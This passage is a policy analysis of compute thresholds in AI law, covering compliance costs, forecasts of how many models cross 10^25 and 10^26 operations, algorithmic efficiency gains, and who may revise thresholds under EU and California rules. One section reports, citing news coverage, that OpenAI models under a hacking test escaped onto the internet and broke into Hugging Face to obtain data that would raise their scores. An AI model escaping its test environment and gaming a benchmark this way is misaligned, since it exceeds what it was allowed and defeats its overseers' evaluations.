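The percentages in the table overstate the burden because they compare compliance costs with the cost of chips, which excludes salaries and failed experiments. If including those doubles the total, every percentage halves. Even then, compliance would add a quarter to the total costs of a company with one model at 10^25, and few investors would overlook that. At 10^26, the same duties would take up a small part of the budget.

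The last two columns show why people worry that incumbents have an advantage. At every level of compute, the company with five models pays a little over a third as much per model as the company with one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, uses similar reasoning to defend compute thresholds. It argues that many start-ups would not survive if every new model needed expensive tests, and that a threshold spares them. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's objection that a 10^25 threshold would favour well-funded laboratories. His objection depends on the same economics. Both arguments weaken if most of the cost turns out to be per model.

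A threshold also gives some developers a reason to train slightly smaller models. A company with one model and a planned run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could stop just short of 10^25, which would avoid $2.5 million in compliance costs and save another $500,000 on chips. It would give up only 9% of its compute, and the model would be barely worse. A company planning 5 × 10^25 operations would have to give up 80%, which would defeat the purpose of the run. We should therefore expect avoidance just above the threshold and very little further up. Regulators might not be able to tell who is doing it. Besides its 33 models, Epoch AI names 22 that it believes are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out.

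As computing prices fall, a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with less money. A start-up that can spend $20 million on chips for one model could buy about 4 × 10^25 operations in 2026. If the number of operations a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, the same budget reaches 10^26 around 2030, and a threshold set at that level would then cover the start-up. Almost nine years after 2026, 10^26 operations would cost only $5 million. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 guarded against this by also making a training cost above $100 million a condition of coverage.

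But cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in large training runs. In Epoch AI's main scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, mostly because investment roughly triples each year. The largest developers therefore reach new thresholds mainly by spending more. Falling chip prices matter most for developers whose budgets aren't growing, and a lawmaker would want to spare those developers from compliance costs.

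### Whether high compute means ability to pay

Transformer calls a compute threshold an excellent way to ensure that only those who can afford testing have to do it. O'Keefe and Frazier agree when the threshold is 10^26 operations. They say any firm training on that scale is necessarily well-capitalised, because that much compute cost roughly $100 million in 2023. But they find it plausible that, if a law applied above $10 million of compute, many firms could spend that much on chips and still find the required tests quite costly.

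Epoch AI's list mostly supports the claim. The developers on it include Google, Meta, NVIDIA and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and there are no universities. The weakest cases are near the bottom of the list, where Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10^25 operations for Mistral Large, from the French start-up Mistral, and the American start-up Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2. A start-up that raised enough money for chips may still have little to spare, because it may have promised its investors a model and spent nearly everything on training it.

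An academic consortium could have enough compute to train a covered model but not enough money to comply. Suppose that several universities win time on a public supercomputer, worth $5 million at market prices, and use it to train a model with 10^25 operations. The computer time would be free to them, but at the compliance costs in the example above, they would still need $2.5 million in cash. The sensible remedy is probably for whoever grants the computer time to add the compliance costs to the grant, since the model may be as capable as a company's.

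Developers who modify other people's models are a larger group. If the original model's compute counted toward the modified version, anyone who spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would take on all the duties that apply to a model of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, even though that figure reflects Meta's wealth rather than their own. The European Commission's one-third rule avoids this, since a modification of Llama 3.1 405B large enough to count would cost about $6 million at the prices above. SB 1047 would initially have covered fine-tuned versions of covered models only when the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

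The European rule protects modifiers of smaller models less well. A third of a 1.2 × 10^25 run is 4 × 10^24 operations, or about $2 million of chips, which is less than the $2.5 million of compliance costs in the example. So the claim that developers using this much compute can afford to comply is sound at 10^26 operations. At 10^25, it holds for most of the companies that have trained such models, but a law with heavy duties shouldn't depend on it.

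### How many models a threshold would cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models above several compute thresholds up to the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning first project the total compute that developers will use for AI, including to run models for customers. Past data on training compute suggest that this total will grow 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply and spending suggests 3.4-fold. They give the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they call subjective, and arrive at about 4.1-fold.

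Next, Kumar and Manning assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models in each tenfold size band together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the band below. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Kumar and Manning ran the forecast 1,000 times with varying inputs. The table gives the median results, with the range containing the middle 90% in brackets.

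| Year | Above 10^25, total by year's end | Above 10^26, total by year's end | Above 10^27, total by year's end | Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

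Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020–2023 and found that their ranges contained every observed count. They had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included those years, so this result is weaker evidence for the forecast than they suggest when they call it considerable. The result for 2024 is a slightly better test, although they had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance. The method gives 23 models above 10^25 by the end of that year, and Epoch AI had found 24.

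Epoch AI's list of 33 models, whose newest entries date from about the middle of 2025, also fits the forecast, since the midpoint between 23 at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025 is 34. Only two listed models have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Two by the middle of 2025 is compatible with a range of 3 to 11 by the end of the year, but the list ends too early to test the forecast for 2026 or later.

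Epoch AI's own projection rises faster, from about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 to around 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2028 figure is at the top of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2027. Epoch AI's scenarios for the start of 2027 already range from about 10 models to about 80. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

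That database includes only notable models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. It covers the largest models well but misses many smaller ones. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations, the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, but counted only 156 of them as notable. A forecast based on the database could therefore greatly underestimate how many models will pass a low threshold.

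The number of models above 10^25 is also not the same as the number the EU will regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that models available only in China fall outside EU law, that it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose, and that models released before August 2025 may be exempt. The forecast could also undercount regulated models, because it leaves out modified versions that might count as new models. Nor does it account for developers possibly releasing fewer models above the threshold in response to the law.

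### Why the count under a relative threshold stays steady

The last column of the table shows the count under a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning's median for this threshold stays between 14 and 16 new models a year. Their figures for the fixed thresholds are running totals, and the total above 10^25 more than triples between 2025 and 2028. Comparing new models with running totals overstates the difference between the two kinds of threshold. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives roughly 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028, and about 17 and 34 above 10^26. The fixed thresholds still cover more new models each year than the relative one.

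A short calculation shows where the steadiness comes from. Call the compute of the largest run L and its share of all training compute s, so that total training compute is L / s. About 90% of it goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If their sizes are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, their average size is about 0.39 L. Dividing the compute by the average size gives:

number of models ≈ 0.9 × (L / s) ÷ 0.39 L ≈ 2.3 / s

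L has dropped out, so the number of models doesn't depend on how large training runs become. Kumar and Manning draw s from a range of 5% to 50%, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 16%. An s of 16% gives about 14 models, almost exactly their median.

The steady count follows from assuming that the largest run's share, s, has no trend from 2025 to 2028. If many more companies began training at the frontier and s fell to 5%, the same formula would give 46 models. If one company pulled far ahead and s rose to 50%, it would give about five. A regulator could plan its staffing more easily around a relative threshold than a fixed one, but it couldn't assume there would be 15 models a year.

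### The regulator's workload

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's median estimates have the number of models above 10^25 passing 20 in 2024 and the number above 10^26 passing 20 during 2026. These totals include models that developers have since withdrawn, so fewer need attention at any one time. But an office that can watch 20 models closely would be overstretched with a threshold of 10^25, and would soon be overstretched with one of 10^26.

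The House draft would provide $300 million over three years, or an average of $100 million a year, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that would oversee the law. If the centre spent a full year's money on examining new models above 10^25, it would have about $2 million for each of the 48 expected in 2028. At 10^26, it would have about $3 million for each of 34. These are not real budgets, because the centre has other work and the draft covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Still, raising the threshold tenfold would probably reduce the 2028 workload less than one might expect, because most new models above 10^25 will by then also be above 10^26.

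A regulator can also reduce the work per model. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models, combined with more staff, as one response to a rising number of covered models; the other is to remove models from the scope. A few hundred models are manageable if officials only have to file a notice and read a short test report for each, but 50 may be too many if they have to send inspectors into each company.

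### Automated compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI itself will make compliance with AI laws cheaper. Future AI agents could attack a model to find its weaknesses, run standard evaluations, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier call this automated compliance, and they note that some frontier developers already use automated testing of this kind.

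Automation should reduce the costs of paperwork and routine testing much more than the cost of delay. If a law made developers hold back the weights of their most advanced models for six months, the wait would cost just as much even with perfect software. Automation also can't replace all human work, because an AI agent can't guard a data centre and some tests need people to interact with a model as its users would.

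In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) expects AI to bring compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain. They also object that a future fall in costs doesn't settle what lawmakers should do before it happens. In LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they concede that it is hard to predict when automated compliance will arrive or how quickly costs will fall in the meantime.

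Their solution is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until software can do most of the compliance work. In their example, the law would penalise the unauthorised export of model weights if training used more than $10 million of compute and the model made it substantially easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%, be available to every covered firm on fair terms, and cost at most $10,000 per model. These numbers are placeholders for lawmakers to change.

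O'Keefe and Frazier apply the idea to the timing of laws and to capping costs, and they don't argue for lower compute thresholds. But cheaper compliance makes a wider scope easier to justify. In the earlier example, a one-model company training with 10^25 operations paid $2.5 million, or half the cost of its chips. If automation cut that to $500,000, a company training with 2 × 10^24 operations would bear the same 50% burden. A lawmaker who had accepted the original burden could then lower the threshold fivefold without making any developer pay a larger share of its chip costs.

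The wider scope would cover more models, and officials would have to handle their reports. O'Keefe and Frazier say that automated compliance works best when regulators automate too. Otherwise, cheap software could let hundreds of developers send long reports to an office with only twenty people to read them. Officials would also have to investigate false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless models would produce about three in a group of 300.

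Waiting for automation is also risky, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge. Dangerous capabilities may arrive before software that can test for them cheaply, and a law with a trigger would then take effect too late. It therefore seems unwise to delay the largest developers' duties until a trigger is met, since these developers can already afford manual tests. A law could apply those duties at 10^26 from the start and extend them to smaller training runs only once the cheap test exists.

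## How a compute threshold misses its target models, and how it is revised

The formula p(x) = c / b takes as given the share of models at each level of compute that a policy ought to reach. That share changes as developers find better training methods, but the threshold in the law does not change with it. A threshold that was right when it was chosen can therefore start to miss its target models.

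### Hooker's critique and the replies to it

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter primer for lawmakers that draws on her essay, argues that compute doesn't determine a model's ability, because cleaner data, better designs and work done after pre-training also improve it. It adds that ability doesn't determine risk, which also depends on what the training data contained, where people use the model and how much safety work its developer has done.

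The primer's most striking examples are small models that outperform larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But compute thresholds are measured in operations, which depend on training data as well as parameters, and Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 3.5 trillion for Falcon. The rule of thumb gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon has more than 20 times as many parameters but used only about five times the compute. That is still a substantial difference between models released seven months apart.

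In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to classify pictures of cats, and a year later other researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. The graphics chips did far more operations per second than the processor cores, which helps explain why compute became cheaper but doesn't show that the task needed fewer operations.

Cohere also thought it unlikely that any existing model met the thresholds of the time. This was reasonable for the 10^26 threshold, but by outside estimates GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra already exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25.

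Using compute as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest, partly answers this, because a filter only has to find models worth examining. The primer compares compute unfavourably with the threshold for low birth weight, which has a direct and well-evidenced link to harm. But low birth weight is also only a reason to look more closely, since many small babies are healthy.

Another reply is that new dangerous abilities should appear first in the largest training runs, where a compute threshold will catch them, and only later in smaller ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that a better training method lets more developers reach an existing ability, but also lets those with the most compute go further than before.

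This is a good defence of a policy meant to give early warning, but a poor one for a policy meant to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands, because a model built two years later with a tenth of the compute can do the same damage unless defences have improved by then. Hooker's side and Heim's were also closer than they might seem. The primer suggests that lawmakers consider thresholds that move over time, clearer counting rules and other tests, possibly alongside compute.

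### How capable models end up below the threshold

Better algorithms are the steadiest reason a compute threshold misses models it was meant to cover. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

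If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. An ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, would have taken about 10^25 by January 2026 and about 4 × 10^24 by December 2026. The uncertainty is large, as the December figure would be 1.5 × 10^25 with a halving time of 14 months and 5 × 10^23 with one of five months. These figures are also extrapolated from data that end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, which is a different ability from finding software flaws.

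Post-training adds to this problem, because the five- to twentyfold gains that Heim and Koessler cite may barely change a model's official compute total. Some of the methods that Cohere lists add nothing to the total because they don't involve training, such as giving a finished model a search tool or letting it look up documents before it answers.

DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation in January 2025 by training a model with about 7 billion parameters on examples produced by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On competition mathematics problems, the small model scored 55.5%, against 79.8% for R1 and 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. These results probably overstate how well the method works in general, since the examples concentrated on step-by-step reasoning and the small model knows much less about the world than GPT-4o does. But narrow gains are still a concern when a policy is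 aimed at one dangerous skill.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that California, unlike the EU, may need to count a larger "teacher" model's compute when deciding whether a smaller model distilled from it is a frontier model. Tracing the teacher is difficult, especially when it is another company's openly available model.

The last cause is compute used when the model runs. A model that writes out long reasoning, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can solve problems that it would fail on the first try. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs a visual puzzle test, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in one setting and 87.5% in another that used 172 times as much compute per puzzle. The training compute was identical. The gain was modest for such a large increase, but on hard tasks an attacker may need only one success.

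A counting rule can't easily include the computation used to generate answers, because users decide how much of it to use after the model is released. Including it would also barely change the total. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million answers of 100,000 tokens each from Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2% of what Meta used to train the model.

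The four causes overlap, so multiplying their sizes together would exaggerate their combined effect. For example, a distilled reasoning model already includes some of the gains from post-training, and it needs run-time compute to reach its full performance.

### Models above the threshold that are no longer targets

The same progress also makes a fixed threshold over-inclusive. OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If compute requirements kept halving every eight months, a developer could match GPT-4 in December 2026 with about 4 × 10^23. The new model would have only the EU's lighter duties for general-purpose models, while GPT-4 would remain above the systemic-risk threshold. Covering an outdated model avoids very little loss (b in the formula is close to zero), since anyone who wants its help can get it from newer models below the threshold.

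Inefficient new models have the same problem. A developer with less efficient methods might need 2 × 10^25 operations to build a model that a rival could build with 4 × 10^24. Under the EU threshold, only the first developer would have to assess systemic risks.

Cohere cites research in which engineers removed a large proportion of a model's parameters without hurting its performance, and other studies in which performance on particular tasks got worse as training compute rose. This is evidence that some training compute is wasted, but developers often learn which parameters they can spare only after training them all, when the operations already count toward the threshold.

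### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. California's Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, uses that number as its threshold for a frontier model. If McCandlish is right, the law doesn't count most of the year's Claude models as frontier models.

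He gave no total for any model and didn't say whether he was counting only pre-training or later training as well, which can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Because the company releases small models as well as large ones, his statement about "most" models would still be true if the strongest Claude models were all above 10^26.

No outsider has verified the claim, and it seems inconsistent with outside estimates. Epoch AI had speculatively estimated Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26. That estimate may have been too high, or Anthropic may have since got better results from smaller runs. If other companies' totals are also lower than outsiders think, forecasts of how many models will pass 10^26 are too high.

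Anthropic had an interest in disclosing this, because it was arguing for a threshold of 10^25 and the disclosure helps its case. But a company trying only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to volunteer that the existing rules don't cover its own products. The statement seems fairly good evidence that a threshold of 10^26 misses some models that lawmakers would want to cover. It is weaker evidence on whether compute is a useful proxy, which depends on whether models with more compute are still more capable. Compute totals for each model would help to answer that.

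### The California review and the Hugging Face breach

McCandlish also said a California review found that the 10^26 threshold on its own did not cover incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* describes how OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark when the models found a way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to get data that would raise their scores.

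The review may be the expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026, but this is unconfirmed. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments, but mentions neither 10^26 nor Hugging Face. It reports a recommendation that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", but gives no minimum company size. The recommendations listed in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also include no new compute threshold, though they do include wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days for critical incidents.

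Another candidate, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), appeared eight days earlier. This Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice names the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape the law for years. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since become an executive at Anthropic.

Whichever review McCandlish meant, the compute threshold is probably not the only reason the breach fell outside the law. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and an analysis of the bill by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), gives the definition. An incident qualifies in any of these cases:

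- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, which means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

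Common Dreams reports no injuries from the breach and no damage on that scale, so only the case of deception could apply, and whether it does is arguable. The models escaped during a test, but the test was of hacking, not deception, and OpenAI would presumably deny that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report, even if both models had used far more than 10^26 operations.

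The narrow definition was partly a concession to the bill's opponents. The committee lists it among the changes made in response to them, which limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. For models below 10^26, the law encourages reports but doesn't require them. Newsom's September 2026 order, which commissioned the November report, asked the experts to consider a definition that covers more kinds of loss of control, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would extend the reporting duty to more models, but a similar breach might still go unreported unless the state also changed the definition.

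### How a fixed number drifts in two directions

Cheaper chips and better algorithms have opposite effects on the scope of a fixed threshold. The table starts with a model trained in 2026 with 10^26 operations, at a chip cost of $50 million. It assumes that the number of operations a dollar buys grows 30% a year and that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months.

| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed for the 2026 model's ability | Cost of those operations |
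|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 million | 10^26 | $50 million |
| 2027 | $38 million | 3.5 × 10^25 | $14 million |
| 2028 | $30 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | $3.7 million |
| 2029 | $23 million | 4.4 × 10^24 | $1 million |

As the price in the second column falls, the threshold covers developers who were never targets. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide to SB 53 by the law firm Orrick, calls this scope creep. The third column shows that targets also leave the scope. By 2029, a developer could reproduce the 2026 model with less than a twentieth of the threshold amount of compute, and the last column suggests that a great many developers could afford to do so.

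A single compute threshold can't keep targeting both models with a certain ability and models at the frontier, because the two targets require moving it in opposite directions. Lawmakers who fear a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, while those who want to watch the newest and least understood models have to raise it as training runs grow.

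Better defences can weaken the case for lowering the threshold. A model that finds a certain kind of software flaw is dangerous until companies have used similar models to find and repair those flaws. After that, lawmakers can stop worrying about models that can do nothing more dangerous. This applies less to biological risks, because vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare than a software update.

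California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary (*California SB 53*, 2025, in ETO AGORA's database of AI legislation).

### Remedies for drift

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold lower than current evidence requires, by a margin that depends on how long the threshold has to last. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the threshold must be divided by about 3 to last one year, 8 to last two years and 23 to last three. So a lawmaker who wants to cover every model as capable as today's 10^26 models, and who expects no revision for two years, would choose about 1.3 × 10^25.

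Post-training can require an even larger margin. If it improves models by another factor of five, the two-year threshold falls to 2.5 × 10^24. A threshold that low would cover many models that aren't targets, at least until algorithms improve enough for models trained with that much compute to become targets. That may be acceptable if developers only have to give notice, but it would be hard to defend if they need a permit.

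Suppose instead that a law uses a relative threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. If the largest is Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, the threshold is 4.6 × 10^25. If the largest run then grew 4.6-fold in a year, as in Epoch AI's main scenario, the threshold would rise to 2.1 × 10^26. Every Claude model below 10^26 would be out of scope, although none had become less capable.

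That is tolerable if the purpose is to keep a regulator's workload steady or to get early notice of models beyond any that exist. It is a flaw in a law about dangerous abilities, because the law would stop covering a dangerous model once a rival trained a larger one. Companies also keep their compute totals secret, so a developer planning a run might not know where the threshold was. A regulator could solve this by publishing the threshold each January, based on the largest run reported in the previous year.

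"Effective compute" tries to correct for better algorithms directly. It multiplies the operations actually used by an efficiency factor, which measures how much better current methods are than those of a base year:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations in December 2026 could be above or below an effective compute threshold of 10^26, depending on which published estimate of the fall in compute requirements the regulator accepts. If requirements halve every eight months, efficiency has improved about 23-fold since the base date of December 2023, and the model's effective compute is 1.1 × 10^26. A halving time of 14 months gives only 3 × 10^25, and a halving time of five months gives 7 × 10^26.

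Using each company's own efficiency would be more accurate in principle, but it depends on trade secrets, and the company would have to run experiments comparing its methods with old ones. The company would also have a strong incentive to understate its efficiency. If the regulator applies one factor to every company, the scheme is mathematically the same as lowering the ordinary threshold on a timetable. For example, an effective threshold of 10^26 with an efficiency factor of 23 is the same as an ordinary threshold of about 4.4 × 10^24. The timetable is easier to explain, and developers could plan for it years ahead.

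SB 53 sets out useful standards for judging these schemes. The California Department of Technology must weigh them when it recommends new definitions, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page quotes them. Developers should be able to tell, before training begins if possible, whether the law will cover them. This should be simple to determine and possible for outsiders to verify. A fixed number does well on all of these standards. A relative threshold does well only if officials announce it in advance, and company-specific effective compute does badly on simplicity and verification.

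Under scheduled review, the threshold remains a simple number that people reconsider regularly. Reviewers can consider factors no formula includes, such as test results from models just below the threshold or a serious incident with a small model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, favoured thresholds that officials can update, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. But the threshold changes only if someone acts on the review, and who that is varies considerably between laws.

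### Who may change the number

| Law or bill | Who proposes a change | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's Government Operations Agency | Yearly regulations |
| SB 53, earlier version | California's Attorney General | Regulations |
| SB 53, as passed | California's Department of Technology, in a yearly report | A new law from the Legislature |
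| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Secretary of Energy | Joint resolution of Congress |

The European Commission has the most freedom to revise its threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, it must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It does so by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted in a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object and can extend this by another three.

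The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported on 9 April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Because such an act faces a three-month objection period, one not yet promised in April could hardly have taken effect by 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

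Bertuzzi describes the threshold as a product of 2023 technology and says tens of models were about to pass it, which is an argument for raising it. At the same time, Anthropic was asking American lawmakers to lower their threshold to the same number. Both positions can be reasonable, because the EU's duties apply to every covered model, whoever makes it, while Anthropic's draft applies only to developers that also have a certain level of revenue or research spending, so the same threshold would cover fewer developers.

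California twice considered giving an agency this kind of power. Under *SB 1047*, the Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations every year to update the definition of a covered model. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. The Assembly committee explains that, in response to opponents' concerns, a later version replaced that power with a report to the Legislature.

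California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports, lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and another every year after that. The Legislature is free to ignore the reports' recommendations. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it will have fallen almost threefold between the first recommendation and that date. Legislators could move faster by passing an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds majority. They also don't have to wait for the report, since they can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

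The threshold in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would be the hardest to adjust. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would bar developers from releasing those that don't comply. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would need a joint resolution. That is about as difficult as passing a new law, because both chambers have to pass the resolution and the president has to sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto.

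It is reasonable to make changes this hard, because moving the threshold decides which companies face a ban on release, and many people would want elected politicians to answer for that. An agency that could change the threshold on its own might also raise it under pressure from industry. But the bill combines a burdensome duty, a high threshold and a slow procedure, so a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could stay outside the bill's scope for years. The Secretary of Energy might know the model is dangerous and still have no power to include it.

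A legislature could let an agency change the threshold only within limits. For example, the law might let the agency lower it by up to a factor of three each year, which roughly matches the measured rate of algorithmic progress, and require a legislative vote for any larger cut. Developers also need protection against changes during a training run. Large runs take months, and a company that planned for 8 × 10^25 operations under a 10^26 threshold would have a fair complaint if the threshold fell to 5 × 10^25 halfway through. Applying a new threshold only to runs that start after its announcement would prevent this for duties that begin during training. For duties that begin at release, such as testing and incident reports, there is less reason to exempt a model just because its training started before the change.

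## Rules for joining compute to a second criterion

No compute threshold can cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and exclude a harmless one trained with 2 × 10^26. A second scope criterion can separate them if it adds information about danger that compute lacks. The law must also specify how the two criteria combine, because the same pair can make a rule much narrower or much wider.

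### Both required, or either sufficient

If a model has to meet both criteria, the law covers fewer models than it would with a compute threshold alone. That can reduce over-inclusion, but it can't bring in a model that the law was meant to cover and the compute threshold missed. If meeting either criterion is enough, the law covers more models. That can reduce under-inclusion, but every harmless model above the compute threshold stays in scope.

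California's SB 1047 switched from joining its criteria with "or" to joining them with "and" within a few months, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 on common benchmarks. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the benchmark test and required a training cost above $100 million in addition to the compute threshold.

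The paper says the cost condition excluded nobody in the short term, because a run of 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimate about $70 million for the chips, in which case the condition might have exempted a few of the cheapest runs. Either way, cost and compute measure nearly the same thing, so the condition did very little to identify dangerous models. It instead protected developers against falling chip prices.

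If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, matching a 10^26 model from 2024 would take about 1.6 × 10^24 operations by 2028. The Senate's version would cover a 2028 model trained with that much compute, but it would also cover a great many models that had become ordinary by then. The final version would not cover the 2028 model, because training it would cost less than $2 million even at 2024 prices, far below the $100 million condition. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but only a new law could have changed the cost condition.

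### Six invented models under five rules

The models in this table are invented. The dangerous ones are the law's targets.

| Model | Training compute | Developer | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | Large | Yes |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | Small | No |
| C | 5 × 10^25 | Large | Yes |
| D | 4 × 10^25 | Small | No |
| E (specialised) | 10^23 | Small | Yes |
| F | 2 × 10^26 | Large | No |

Here is how five rules would treat them:

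| Rule | Models covered | Hits | Misses | Needless coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | A, B, F | 1 | 2 (C, E) | 2 (B, F) |
| Above 10^26 and a large developer | A, F | 1 | 2 (C, E) | 1 (F) |
| Above 10^26 or dangerous | A, B, C, E, F | 3 | 0 | 2 (B, F) |
| Above 10^25 and a large developer | A, C, F | 2 | 1 (E) | 1 (F) |
| Above 10^25, then a capability test | A, C | 2 | 1 (E) | 0 |

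At a threshold of 10^26, adding the size condition exempts B without exempting any target. This is partly luck, because B would have been a third miss if it had been dangerous.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 while keeping the size condition brings in C but not D. The resulting rule covers three models, two of which are targets. A 10^26 threshold alone also covers three, but only one is a target. Anthropic's draft bill has roughly this form. The example shows why it can be sensible to combine a lower compute threshold with a test of company size, but six models chosen for illustration can't show how often this works in practice.

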